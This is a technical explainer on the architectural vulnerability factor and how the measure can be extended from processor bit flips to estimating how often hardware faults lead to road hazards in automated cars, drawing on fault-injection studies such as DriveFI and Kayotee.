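# The architectural vulnerability factor in automotive computing: estimating how often a fault leads to a hazard

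## What the architectural vulnerability factor measures, in a processor and in a car

The architectural vulnerability factor, or AVF, is the probability that a fault in a given part of a computer causes a visible error in a program's output. Engineers at Intel and the University of Michigan defined it in 2003 for the design of processors. Many faults in a chip have no effect that a user would notice, so a designer who treats every fault as a failure adds protection that the product doesn't need. Researchers have begun to extend the idea to automated cars, which depend on computers to steer and brake. They ask what share of all the faults that could arise in the car's hardware or software would lead to a dangerous situation on the road.

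### Faults, errors and hazards

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides a common vocabulary for malfunctions. A fault is the cause of a malfunction, such as a flipped bit or a programming mistake. An error is the wrong value or state that the fault produces inside the system. A failure happens when the error reaches the outside and the system stops doing its job correctly. Many errors never cause a failure. A fault can also lie dormant, as a bad line of code does until some input makes the program run it. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has a section on the same progression from faults to errors to failures (ISO, 2018).

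For cars, we also need the term *hazard*, which means a vehicle state that can lead to harm, such as having too little room to stop or drifting out of the lane. A hazard may not become an accident, for example if the driver behind brakes in time.

Faults also differ in how long they last. Infineon, a maker of automotive chips, explains in its documentation that a permanent fault stays, whereas the effect of a transient fault goes away once the circuit resets or writes a new value. An intermittent fault, such as a poor connection that opens only when the chip is hot, comes and goes.

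The 2003 engineers had in mind transient faults, particularly those caused by radiation. Traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging emit alpha particles, and cosmic rays produce showers of neutrons in the atmosphere. An alpha particle is charged, so it knocks electrons loose as it passes through the silicon. A neutron has no charge, but it can react with the nucleus of an atom in the chip, which then throws out charged fragments that knock electrons loose. Nearby transistors collect the loose charge, and if enough accumulates, a stored 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. The circuit is undamaged, and the next write to that bit replaces the wrong value. This is usually called a "soft error", although in the vocabulary above the flip itself is a fault. Neutron flux increases with altitude, and at the height of Denver it is three to five times what it is at sea level.

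### The factor in a processor

Reliability engineers measure failure rates in FIT, short for failures in time. One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 years, or about 8.76 million hours, has a rate of about 114 FIT. The unit is convenient because a chip's rate is the sum of the rates of its parts. Around 2003, a typical bit of on-chip storage had a raw rate of only 0.001 to 0.01 FIT at sea level, but a processor has a great many bits.

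The raw rate counts flips, whether or not they matter. To get from there to errors that somebody could notice, the 2003 rule is a single multiplication:

error rate of a structure = raw fault rate of the structure × AVF of the structure

A "structure" here is a functional part of the processor, such as a queue of waiting instructions or a set of registers. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos (2021), in *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack*, express the raw rate as the rate per bit times the number of bits, then sum over all the structures to get the processor's rate.

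The AVF of a branch predictor is 0%. This circuit predicts which way a program will go at its next fork, so that the processor can start work early. If a particle flips a bit in it, the prediction may be wrong, in which case the processor discards the work it did too soon and takes the other path. The program runs a little slower, but its result is the same. The AVF of the committed program counter is effectively 100%. It holds the address that determines which instructions the processor actually carries out, so a flipped bit there sends the processor to the wrong ones and almost certainly ruins the result. Most structures lie between these extremes, and engineers can estimate their AVF by tracking which stored bits the program still needs.

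The AVF can determine whether a design needs protection against bit flips. The 2003 paper's example is a hypothetical processor with 200,000 vulnerable bits at 0.001 FIT (failures per billion hours) each, or 200 FIT of raw faults. IBM's target at the time for undetected errors in one of its server lines was 114 FIT. If every bit flip caused an error, the processor would miss that target and need protection for a good part of its storage. With an AVF of 10%, it produces 20 FIT of errors and meets the target without protection.

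A fault is masked when its effect disappears along the way. An unmasked fault has one of two outcomes. Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that nothing in the system detects. A detected unrecoverable error (DUE) is visible, for instance as a crash or a hang, but the system cannot repair it.

Error-correcting code (ECC) is the standard defence for memory. The memory stores a few extra bits calculated from the data, and recalculates them whenever it reads the data back. If the two sets differ, the pattern of differences shows which bit has flipped, and the circuit flips it back. The common version can correct one wrong bit in a word and detect, but not correct, two. Simpler schemes only detect errors. Turning silent corruptions into detected errors is a clear gain on most computers, but in a car on a motorway it helps only if something else can take control when the computer stops.

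AVF depends on what counts as an output, and this matters more for cars than it did for servers. The 2003 paper defines an output as a value that the program sends to an input/output device, but points out that this boundary can move. When the same program runs under a debugger, variables that no user would have seen become outputs, so faults in them start to count and the AVF rises, even though the hardware is identical. In a car, the boundary moves outward, past the last value that the program sends, because what the car does with that value also matters.

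### The factor in a car

Driving computers have much the same layout from one developer to the next. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe it for two systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, which they tested with a tool called DriveFI. Sensors such as cameras and lidar (a laser rangefinder) supply raw data, which a first layer of software cleans up. Perception software finds lanes, signs, vehicles and pedestrians, combines data from different sensors, and tracks each object from frame to frame. Localization works out where the car is, and prediction estimates where other road users are heading. Planning then chooses a path, and control converts it into throttle, brake and steering commands. These travel over the car's internal network to the actuators, the mechanisms that carry them out. The cycle repeats as the car moves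 and the sensors supply new data.

Suppose a bit flips in the graphics processor (GPU), which does much of the heavy calculation, and the throttle command comes out wrong. The 2003 definition counts this as a visible error in the output, whether or not it endangers the people in the car. Jha and colleagues give several reasons why it usually doesn't. Production systems recalculate everything 60 to 100 times a second, so fresh values replace the bad ones before a transient fault has much time to do damage. At 33.5 metres per second, roughly an American motorway speed limit, a car covers only about half a metre in a sixtieth of a second. The software also smooths out errors, with a Kalman filter that weighs each new measurement against the system's prediction and a feedback controller that prevents abrupt changes in the commands. Even a wrong command is not dangerous at many moments of a drive.

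That last factor can also make a fault dangerous. In one of the DriveFI examples, a car is accelerating at that same speed with 20 metres more than it needs to stop. A human driver changes lanes in front of it, and the margin shrinks to 2 metres. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and even full braking can no longer prevent a collision. A few seconds earlier, the same wrong command might well have done no harm. The processor is the same in both cases, so an analysis of the processor alone could not distinguish them.

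So the car needs its own version of the factor. Call it the hazard-level AVF: the probability that a fault in a given component leads to a hazard on the road. The path from one to the other has intermediate stops, which Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Kayotee*, lay out for a fault injector they built at the University of Illinois and NVIDIA. A hardware fault that escapes masking becomes an error in the software's internal state. An error that survives the software becomes a wrong actuator command. A wrong command may then breach the car's safety margin, and a breach may lead to an accident. Leaving out the accident, the probability of a hazard H given a fault F is a product of three terms:

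P(H given F) = P(E given F) × P(A given E) × P(H given A)

Here E is an error in the driving software and A is a wrong command to the actuators. The first term depends mostly on the chip and the program running on it. The second depends on how much the driving software filters out. The third depends on the car's mechanics and the traffic around it. A computer that crashes or hangs sends no command. The simplest way to include these failures is to count a missing command as a wrong one and have the third term also reflect whether a backup system takes over in time.

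As an example with invented numbers, suppose the arithmetic units of a GPU have a raw rate of 500 FIT. Of the faults in them, 10% leave an error in the driving software. Of those errors, 20% change a command to the actuators, and 1% of the changed commands lead to a hazard. The product is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or two hazards for every 10,000 faults. An engineer who counts every fault that changes a command would report an AVF of 2% and an error rate of 10 FIT, while one who counts only the faults that lead to a hazard would report 0.02% and 0.1 FIT, which is one hazard in ten billion hours. Both results are correct for the same chip, and they differ by a factor of 100 because the engineers counted different outcomes as errors.

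Measuring the formula's three terms separately and multiplying the results is risky, because each term has to hold for the particular cases that the previous stage lets through, and those are not a random selection. Suppose the invented 1% comes from a separate experiment in which someone corrupted commands at random moments of a drive. Suppose also that the whole 1% comes from a few tight moments, which make up 1% of the drive and in which any wrong command is a hazard. If GPU faults reach the actuators twice as often in those moments as in the drive as a whole (4% of the time rather than 2%), the true hazard-level AVF is 0.04%, twice the result of the multiplication.

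*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) points out that hazards often arise only at specific moments of a drive. Even inside an ordinary processor, measuring the layers separately can mislead. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos compared two small programs, one that sorts data and one that computes a cryptographic hash. When they injected faults at the software level, the sorting program appeared almost two times less vulnerable than the hashing program. When they injected faults into the simulated hardware and followed them to the output, the sorting program was almost two times more vulnerable, so a designer relying on the software-level measurement would have protected the wrong program.

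The alternative is to run the whole chain at once in closed-loop simulation, where the driving software's commands move a simulated car and so change what it senses next. Testers flip a bit, let the software keep running, and watch what the car does. *Kayotee* and DriveFI both work this way, as does the test rig in *FaultGene* (2026), which flips bits in CPU and GPU registers while the driving software is running. The formula is still useful with such a setup because it shows where in the chain the faults disappear.

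### How the term entered automotive work

Makers of automotive chips adopted the factor more or less unchanged. Texas Instruments (2020), in guidance on estimating failure rates for car electronics, defines AVF as the chance that a soft error in part of a chip's design affects the final output of the chip's function. This definition still stops at that output and does not cover what happens on the road. Other engineers in the field use the term "de-rating" instead, which can be ambiguous. Efody's *Whose fault is it?*, a paper on fault analysis for ISO 26262, uses "de-rating factor" at one point for the share of faults that the design masks and at another for the share that turn into failures. The second meaning is close to AVF, and the first is 100% minus the second.

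In research on automated driving, the term appears in one sentence of the 2019 DriveFI paper, as "architecture vulnerability factor". Jha and colleagues first injected random faults into DriveAV's GPU computations and saw no hazards. They then used a statistical model to search for critical scenes in Apollo's simulated drives. A scene is one moment of a drive, corresponding to one camera frame, and it is critical if the car is safe in it but a single fault could make it unsafe. They suggested that designers could inject random faults only in those scenes to help them understand the AVF. This makes sense because an experimenter who almost never sees a hazard from random faults needs to test scenes where hazards are more likely.

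They proposed this use but did not publish such a factor. Instead, they published a score for software modules that measures how often the car strayed outside the range of its fault-free runs, which can happen without the run becoming hazardous. *Kayotee* gives no figures either, because NVIDIA's restrictions kept the results out of the paper. The name of an earlier tool from the Illinois group, *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), can also confuse a reader searching for the term. It stands for "Autonomous Vehicle Fault Injector", and its resemblance to AVF is a coincidence.

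Anyone who carried out the DriveFI proposal would also have to avoid treating the result as the factor for the whole drive. The search found 68 critical scenes among 7,200, a little under 1%. Suppose, again with an invented number, that 5% of random faults in those scenes led to a hazard, so that the factor for the worst moments of the drive was 5%. If faults in all the other scenes were harmless, the factor for the whole drive would be about 0.05%, a hundred times lower. On real roads, it would depend on how often such scenes occur.

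## Calculating the factor from a processor's design

The obvious way to measure an AVF is to flip bits and see what the program does. Each flip tests only one bit at one moment, so a good estimate takes many simulated runs. The engineers who defined the factor in 2003 also wanted figures early in a design, when they had a simulator that predicted the processor's speed but no detailed description of its circuits. Their method follows an ordinary run of a program, without injecting faults, and works out when each stored bit matters to the result.

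### Which bits the program needs

A bit is "ACE" if the program needs it for architecturally correct execution, meaning that flipping it could change the final output. Any other bit is "un-ACE". A storage cell can hold ACE bits at some times and un-ACE bits at others, and its AVF is the fraction of time it holds ACE bits. If it holds them for one million of a run's ten million clock cycles, its AVF is 10%, because a particle that strikes the cell at a random moment has a 10% chance of hitting an ACE bit.

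The engineers treated every bit as ACE unless they could prove otherwise. Any gap in their knowledge therefore makes the processor look more vulnerable than it is, so the result is an upper limit on the AVF.

Many bits are un-ACE because of how the processor works. Some cells are idle, and others hold wrong-path instructions, which the processor started early on a bad guess and will discard. The branch predictor and similar circuits hold only un-ACE bits. A bit also becomes un-ACE after its last use. For example, an instruction may stay in a queue after the processor has issued it for the last time, and a flip during that wait has no effect.

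Other bits belong to instructions that the processor completes but that have no bearing on the output. In the 2003 simulations, only about 45% of completed instructions could affect it. Nearly all the rest were of four kinds:

| Kind of instruction | Share of completed instructions | Why the output doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| No-operation | 26% | It only fills a gap, for example to line up the instructions around it |
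| Dynamically dead | about 20% | Nothing that affects the output uses its result |
| Predicated false | 6.7% | It has a condition attached, and the condition is false |
| Prefetch | 1.5% | It only fetches data early, to save time |

In the simulated processor, each entry in the queue of waiting instructions took up about 100 bits. The analysis counted 19 of them as ACE even when the instruction was dead. Five were control bits. Seven specified the operation, and a flip there could turn the instruction into a different one or crash the machine. The last seven specified where to put the result, and a flip there could write the useless result over a value that the program needed.

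Some bits of useful data don't matter either, because the calculation ignores them, which is called logical masking. If a program combines a number with a mask that sets its lowest eight bits to 1, the earlier values of those bits are irrelevant. The 2003 analysis covered only the simpler cases, and programs can recover from wrong values in other ways. *A Characterization of Instruction-level Error Derating and its Implications for Error Detection* (Cook and Zilles, 2008) sorts the ways programs recover from wrong values into six categories. One is comparison, where a program that checks whether a number exceeds 100 takes the same path for 250 as for 251. Another is the "lucky load", where the program reads from the wrong address but happens to find the right value there.

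Whether a result is dead depends on later instructions, so the simulator kept each completed instruction in a window of 40,000 instructions and checked whether anything used its result. Instructions that this check could not settle, together with those left over when the simulation stopped, made up about 1% of the total.

### From bits to a percentage

The AVF of a whole structure is the average of its cells, provided that they all have the same raw fault rate:

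AVF = average number of ACE bits in the structure per cycle ÷ total number of bits in the structure

A simulator can calculate a structure's architectural vulnerability factor by adding up the cycles that every ACE bit spends in the structure, then dividing by the total number of bits in the structure times the number of cycles in the run.

There is also a shortcut, which uses Little's law from the theory of queues. The average number of people in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive times the average length of their stay, so if two people come in each minute and stay for ten, the shop holds 20 on average. The same is true of bits passing through a processor:

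AVF = (ACE bits arriving per cycle × average number of cycles they stay) ÷ total number of bits in the structure

The stay includes only the time for which the bits remain ACE. The 2003 engineers tried a version that counts whole instructions instead of bits, on a queue with room for 64 instructions. In their test of ammp, a chemistry simulation, 0.23 ACE instructions entered the queue per cycle and each remained ACE for 92 cycles. The queue therefore held an average of 0.23 × 92, or about 21, ACE instructions, which gives an AVF of 21 ÷ 64, or 33%. The program lucas, which tests for prime numbers, has the same AVF because its ACE instructions arrive more than five times as fast, at 1.23 per cycle, but remain ACE for only 17 cycles.

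Averaged over all the test programs, the shortcut gave 19% for the queue, while the full count of bits gave 28%. The shortcut's figure is lower because it counts a whole instruction as un-ACE even when some of its bits are ACE, such as 19 of the bits in a dead instruction. This version of the shortcut can therefore underestimate the factor, so a designer can't treat its result as an upper limit. However, counters built into a real chip can often supply both numbers the shortcut needs, with no simulation.

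### What the 2003 study found

The engineers simulated a processor similar to Intel's Itanium 2. They ran 26 programs from SPEC CPU2000, a standard collection for comparing processor speeds, and analysed 100 million instructions from each. They calculated the AVF of the instruction queue and of the execution units, which do the arithmetic.

The average cell in the queue held an ACE bit 28% of the time and an un-ACE bit 42% of the time, and was idle for the remaining 30%. The first estimate for the execution units was 11%. Accounting for logical masking lowered this by half a percentage point, and accounting for unused lanes in the data paths lowered it by another 1.5 points, to 9%.

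The queue has a higher factor mainly because instructions spend longer waiting in it than executing. Some instructions also pass through the execution units more than once because they start before their data has arrived from memory, and only the last pass affects the result. The execution units also include two pipelines for floating-point arithmetic (calculations with fractions), which are mostly idle when a program works with whole numbers.

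Both figures depend heavily on the program. The queue's AVF ranged from 14% to 47%, and the execution units' from 4% to 27%. Floating-point programs averaged 31% for the queue, against 25% for the others, because they tend to have slow instructions and few wrong guesses, which keeps the queue full of useful work. An upper limit calculated for one program therefore does not apply to another. A company designing a chip for cars would have to run driving software on its simulator, with realistic sensor data, because a low AVF on office or scientific programs would be weak evidence of a low AVF in a car.

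Intel engineers extended the analysis in 2005 to structures that hold data, including the cache, a small fast memory inside the processor. After the program writes a byte, the byte is ACE until the last time the program reads it. From then until something overwrites it, a flip is harmless. The data in a simulated 16-kilobyte cache had an AVF of 6%, while a buffer for translating memory addresses had one of 36%. A large structure with a low AVF can still dominate a chip's error rate, because the rate also depends on the number of bits.

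### How far the estimates overshoot

An upper limit on the AVF is safe, but it can be too high to be useful. The hypothetical processor, for example, has 200 FIT of raw faults and a target of 114 FIT. If the analysis gives an AVF of 70% when the true value is 28%, the designer will expect 140 FIT of errors and add protection, although the unprotected chip would produce only 56 FIT.

Wang, Mahesri and Patel (2007), in *Examining ACE analysis reliability estimates using fault-injection*, compared a simple and a refined version of ACE analysis with a rigorous fault-injection study. Even the refined version gave a vulnerability two to three times too high for an instruction scheduler, the circuit that decides which waiting instruction goes next.

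Intel engineers, two of whom had helped to invent the method, published a rebuttal, *Computing Accurate AVFs using ACE Analysis on Performance Models* (Biswas, Racunas and colleagues, 2008). The paper rejected the claim that the method's accuracy was limited in practice because the missing detail was hard to model. The engineers found that they could improve accuracy by 40% or more with small additions, such as modeling the pointers that mark where a circuit reads and writes next, or modeling how one structure depends on another. They compared predicting AVF to predicting a processor's speed, which a simulator also does less accurately if it leaves out detail.

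The two groups agreed that the method overestimates the factor but disagreed about how much work it takes to correct this. The rebuttal doesn't eliminate the overestimate. If a 40% gain in accuracy means an estimate 40% lower, an estimate that was 2.5 times the true value would still be 1.5 times the true value.

Later results for a different structure are close to that. In *rACE*, Chatzidimitriou and Gizopoulos traced a program's run backwards, which let them link parts of the run to the output and to the path the program took. They tested the method on the register file, the processor's small store of values in current use. Compared with fault injection, it overestimated the AVF by a factor of 1.45 on average, while basic ACE analysis overestimated it by a factor of 2.3 and refined versions by 1.8. Reverse tracing also predicts whether a fault will silently corrupt the output or crash the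 program, which ordinary ACE analysis doesn't distinguish. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos said they used fault injection rather than ACE analysis to compare hardware and software measurements because ACE analysis overestimates the AVF and lacks detail about outcomes.

The analysis also leaves gaps, because a performance simulator models queues and caches but not most of the individual storage bits in the rest of the circuit. In *A Fast and Accurate Analytical Technique to Compute the AVF*, Raasch, Biswas and colleagues estimated AVFs for these bits by calculating values at the points where data enters and leaves the modelled structures, then spreading those values through a map of the circuit's connections. They applied this to every such bit in a modern processor, and the results correlated well with particle-beam tests of real chips. This is the most reassuring evidence for the analytical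 approach, because it compares the results with real hardware rather than another simulation.

Fault injection has become faster. *AVGI*, by Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, describes an injection-based method that takes orders of magnitude less time than ordinary injection and keeps its accuracy. *FT-Pilot* (2026) injected flips into every register of a set of training circuits, labelled the most vulnerable registers in each, and trained a neural network to pick out such registers from a circuit's design. ACE analysis still has the advantage that it can start before anyone has written a detailed circuit description, and it also shows why a particular bit doesn't matter.

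### Permanent faults and late signals

ACE analysis assumes that a fault flips a stored bit once. A permanent fault, such as a wire stuck at 0, is there for every instruction that uses the wire, and does harm only when the correct value would have been 1. It can also sit in a circuit that stores nothing, such as an adder. Bower, Hower and colleagues (2006), in *Applying Architectural Vulnerability Analysis to Hard Faults in the Microprocessor*, proposed a separate measure for these cases, the hard-fault architectural vulnerability factor (H-AVF). For each type of fault, it is:

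H-AVF = number of wrong results ÷ (number of instructions × number of places where a fault could be)

The designer counts the wrong results by checking every instruction against a fault in every possible location. The share of wrong results is then added up across the types of fault, usually stuck at 0 and stuck at 1. For example, an adder with 1,000 possible fault locations that performs ten additions has 10,000 combinations to check. If faults stuck at 0 spoil the result in 600 of them and faults stuck at 1 in 900, the H-AVF is 600/10,000 + 900/10,000 = 0.15.

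Bower and colleagues measured an H-AVF of 0.149 for a 64-bit adder, 0.084 for a register file and 0.005 for a cache. They then added protection and allowed for the extra transistors, which can develop faults too. Error-correcting code made the register file about 8.4 times more tolerant of permanent faults, and the cache about 5.8 times. For the adder, they used three copies that vote on the answer. This reduced its H-AVF roughly ninefold but took 3.3 times as many transistors, so the net gain was a factor of 2.8.

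H-AVF is useful for comparing designs in this way, but a low value doesn't mean that a drive is likely to be trouble-free. H-AVF is an average per instruction, and a processor carries out billions of instructions a second. A permanent fault in a busy circuit could do damage with each one.

Signals that arrive late need another version of the factor. In *DelayAVF*, Deutsch, Sridharan and colleagues studied tiny manufacturing defects that occasionally delay a signal by less than one clock cycle, so that a circuit stores the old value instead of the new one. Such defects are one suspected cause of silent corruptions that large cloud companies have reported and that particles alone can't explain. In a small open-source processor, adding error-correcting code to the register file cut its AVF to zero for particle strikes but not for delays. If the signal that selects a row of memory comes late,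 the circuit can pick up the previous row again. That row's data and check bits match, so the code detects no error. Deutsch and colleagues also found that the processor's structures ranked differently in vulnerability to the two kinds of fault. A chip supplier that quotes an AVF to a car maker should therefore specify the kind of fault as well as the program.

### What a car maker can use it for

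ISO 26262 requires companies to analyse rigorously how transient faults affect a car's safety goals, but Efody calls the number of possible combinations of fault and circuit state practically infinite. ACE analysis does not need to sample these combinations, because one run covers every bit that the simulator models. However, according to Xue (2024), in *Evaluating Hardware Reliability in the Presence of Soft Errors*, the standard suggests simulation-based fault injection for evaluating reliability. ACE analysis therefore fits most naturally at the start, when a chip's designers are deciding which queues, buffers and register files need protection. The chip supplier will usually do this analysis, because few car makers have a detailed simulator of another company's processor.

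The result is also an upper bound on the hazard-level AVF, because a flip that leaves every output of the driving software unchanged can't cause a hazard. (Such a flip may slow the program down, but a wrong branch prediction delays it by only a few nanoseconds, and the software has more than ten milliseconds for each round of calculations.) So if at most 9% of flips in the execution units change an output, at most 9% can lead to a hazard. If that bound meets the safety target, engineers can clear the structure without simulating the car.

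The actual hazard-level AVF is much harder to calculate than the limit. If the software stores a throttle command of 0.2 as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the lowest bit changes the command by about 0.000000015, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into a 38-digit number. ACE analysis counts both bits as necessary because both change the output. Neural networks make the overcount worse because they tolerate some noise in their inputs and calculations. According to *ENFOR-SA* (2026), this tolerance can mask hardware faults that have already reached the software, so a structure that exposes many faults may still have a low AVF for the network as a whole.

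Treating small changes in a command as harmless would not fix this, because the method depends on having a correct output to compare with, and a car has no single correct sequence of commands. If a fault makes the car brake slightly harder, it will soon be a little further back and moving a little slower than it would have been. Its cameras then record different images, and every later command may differ from those in the fault-free run, even though the car is driving well. Even without a fault, software that runs many tasks in parallel can produce different results depending on which task finishes first. The 2003 paper mentions this complication for parallel programs but avoids it by studying only a single processor.

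For a dead instruction, the analyst can prove from the fault-free run alone that a bit flip is harmless, because nothing that affects the output uses the result. A throttle command is used by the actuators, so to show that a wrong one is harmless, the analyst has to know what the car would have done next, how the software would have responded, and whether the car would have kept enough room to stop. A fault-free run doesn't contain this information, so the analyst has to inject the wrong command into a simulation of the drive and continue the simulation from there.

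## Defining the hazardous outcome before injecting anything

Continuing the simulation shows what the car does after a fault, but someone still has to decide which runs count as hazardous. Until they do, the hazard-level AVF has no value. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. In 5,640 simulated runs, they began corrupting data from the radar, camera or other sensors at a random moment and continued until the run ended. The throttle, brake or steering output differed from the fault-free output in 93.5% of the runs. The car reached a hazardous state in 29.0%, and in 15.5% it did so without any alert to the driver. Any of these three numbers could pass for the system's vulnerability. (All are high because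 the faults lasted so long, unlike a bit flip in a register.)

The denominator also needs a definition. In a second set of 5,640 runs, Rubaiyat and colleagues injected each fault only if a dangerous situation arose, such as closing quickly on the vehicle ahead. In about a third of the runs, no such situation arose, so they injected no fault. The 1,316 hazards were 35.8% of the faults that took effect, but only 23.3% of the runs. The probability of a hazard *given a fault* has to use the first figure.

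### From a masked fault to an accident

Jha and colleagues define an ordered series of outcomes in *Kayotee*. Their tool monitors values throughout the system, including the types of object the software recognises, its commands to the actuators, and the car's movements.

| Outcome | What happens in the run |
|---|---|
| Masked | Every monitored value stays within its expected range |
| Activated | A monitored value leaves that range, or the software crashes or hangs |
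| Detected unrecoverable error (DUE) | The activated fault causes a crash or hang |
| Silent data corruption (SDC) | The activated fault changes a monitored value in the driving software without a crash or hang |
| Actuation error | The corruption produces a wrong command to the actuators |
| Breach of the safety envelope, traffic violation, or both | The car no longer has room to stop, or breaks a traffic rule |
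| Accident | The breach ends in a collision |

The hazard is the second-to-last stage in the sequence of outcomes. It isn't clear whether traffic violations should count as hazards, since running a red light at an empty junction endangers nobody at that moment. The DriveFI study left traffic rules out because they vary from place to place.

### How much room the car has left

In the DriveFI paper, Jha and colleagues express the car's margin as a "safety potential":

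safety potential = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop

The car is safe when the result is positive both lengthwise and sideways. Lane edges count as fixed objects, so drifting towards one reduces the sideways margin. The stopping distance model assumes that the car brakes at a set maximum rate and holds its steering angle. It ignores skidding, slopes and road conditions.

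On a straight road, the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate. If the car in the earlier example, travelling at 33.5 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, it needs 33.5² ÷ 16, or 70.1 metres, to stop. If a fault adds 0.5 m/s to its speed, it needs 34² ÷ 16, or 72.3 metres, which is about 2.1 metres more. A car with a margin of 2 metres would then be about 0.1 metres short, while one with a margin of 20 metres would still have almost 18.

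The result depends on the assumed braking rate. DriveFI defines the stopping distance by the maximum *comfortable* deceleration, so a car with a negative safety potential might still avoid a collision by braking harder. *Kayotee* uses a braking distance of 64 metres from 55 miles per hour (24.6 m/s), which implies a deceleration of 4.7 m/s². At that rate, the extra 0.5 m/s would add 3.6 metres to the stopping distance instead of 2.1.

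*Kayotee* also includes the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, which the DriveFI formula omits. An alert human driver takes about 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to react. A computer may need as long as one camera frame to recognise the hazard, plus the time to send the command. The DriveFI example assumes 30 rounds of calculations a second, so at 33.5 m/s the car covers 1.1 metres in one round, which is more than half of the 2-metre margin.

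DriveFI defines the other term in the subtraction as the distance that the car can travel without a collision, but later describes it as the distance to the nearest object in the car's path. These definitions can give different results in moving traffic. If the object is a vehicle 50 metres ahead and also moving at 33.5 m/s, the car counts as unsafe under the second definition because it needs 70 metres to stop. *Kayotee* avoids this problem by predicting where the two vehicles would collide and measuring the distance to that point.

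### Where studies have drawn the line

DriveFI used the safety potential to search for dangerous faults but counted hazards by a simpler rule, based on how close the car came to an obstacle and how far it strayed from the lane centre. Rubaiyat and colleagues use headway, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's speed, as does *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)*, which describes a fault injector called STAFI.

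| Study | Too close | Out of position | Other hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveFI | Less than 1.0 m from the nearest obstacle in the car's path | More than 0.80 m from the lane centre | None |
| *Kayotee* | Stopping distance exceeds the distance to a collision | Distance from the lane centre changes by more than 0.5 m | Traffic violations |
| Rubaiyat and colleagues | Safe headway of about 2 to 3 seconds | Leaves the lane | Full stop with no vehicle ahead |
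| STAFI | Breaks the safe following distance (example headway: 2.5 seconds) | Leaves the lane | None |

The same run can be hazardous under one of these rules and not under another. At 35 miles per hour, the starting speed in the STAFI simulations, a headway of 2.5 seconds is 39 metres. A car that closes to 30 metres at that speed breaks a 2.5-second rule, but its distance is still far above DriveFI's 1-metre limit. A car that stops gently 0.9 metres behind another breaks DriveFI's rule even though it is standing still.

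The choice of lane limit also affects which runs count as hazardous. A car 2 metres wide touches the line of a 3.6-metre lane when it is 0.8 metres off centre, so DriveFI's 0.80-metre limit roughly marks the moment the car leaves the lane, while a limit of 0.5 metres from the centre gives earlier warning. In one set of DriveFI runs with repeated random faults, Baidu's Apollo strayed as far as 0.7 metres from the centre. None of those runs was hazardous under DriveFI's limit, but at least one would have been under the 0.5-metre limit.

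The *AVFI* paper measures the whole trip instead. Jha and colleagues report traffic violations per kilometre, accidents per kilometre, and the mission success rate, which is the share of trips the car completes within a fixed time. They also measure the time from the fault to the first violation. A longer time is better because it gives the system more opportunity to correct itself.

None of these is the probability that a fault leads to a hazard. Ten violations in ten kilometres could all come from one run, or from ten runs with one violation each. The mission success rate counts a car that pulls over safely after a fault as a failure. *FaultGene* also uses this measure. When the test rig dropped 10% of camera frames, a car completed about 55% of its overtaking runs and 94% of its runs behind another vehicle. Overtaking was more sensitive to lost frames, but these rates don't show how many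 of the failed runs were dangerous. To calculate the factor, testers need to record whether a hazard occurred in each run.

### How long to watch

ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The car's safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within that time. For example, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² is travelling at a steady 33.5 m/s with a steady margin when a lasting fault adds 1 m/s² of acceleration. A margin of 2 metres disappears in about half a second, and a margin of 20 metres in a little over three seconds. A safety mechanism that takes one second to detect the fault and react would be fast enough only with the larger margin.

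The standard requires engineers to identify this interval and divide it appropriately, but according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), it gives them very little guidance on how. In *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) add that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. They propose a score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed, visibility and road conditions. The event begins when the score passes a threshold, and the interval is the shortest time from the fault to that point in any test. This makes the measurement repeatable, although people still have to choose a threshold for each kind of hazard and situation.

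Testers should watch for longer than this interval, because it is the time the *fastest* fault takes. The STAFI runs lasted 60 seconds unless an accident ended them sooner. In tests with random injection times, the experimenters flipped bits between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, which left at least 20 seconds to see the effects. Among runs with randomly chosen bits, those that became hazardous took an average of 13.9 seconds, so a ten-second watch would have missed some of them.

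Watching for longer also picks up more hazards that the fault didn't cause. Those late hazards may be an example, because the car left its lane no more often with random flips than with none. It makes sense to watch every run for the same length of time after the injection, and to watch the same stretch of the drive in runs without faults. Otherwise a fault near the end of a drive will look safer than an identical one near the start.

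### Crashes, safe stops and severity

In *Kayotee*'s classification of fault outcomes, only silent corruption, not a software crash or hang, leads to wrong commands and accidents. Crashes and hangs followed 7.35% of the random GPU faults in the DriveFI study, but it did not count them as hazards either, because Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle them.

There is a reasonable case for this. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) notes that a car can usually reach a state of minimal risk in much less time than the whole trip takes, so a safety system can abandon the trip to protect people, which isn't possible for an aircraft over an ocean. But when openpilot lost its radar or camera data in the 2018 tests, it alerted the driver and stopped controlling the car without slowing it down first.

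Rubaiyat and colleagues count an unnecessary full stop as a hazard because the vehicle behind may run into the car. DriveFI's scenarios had no vehicle behind, and its hazard rules covered only obstacles ahead and the car's position in the lane. A fault that made the car brake hard for no reason was therefore unlikely to count as a hazard, even if it would be dangerous in traffic.

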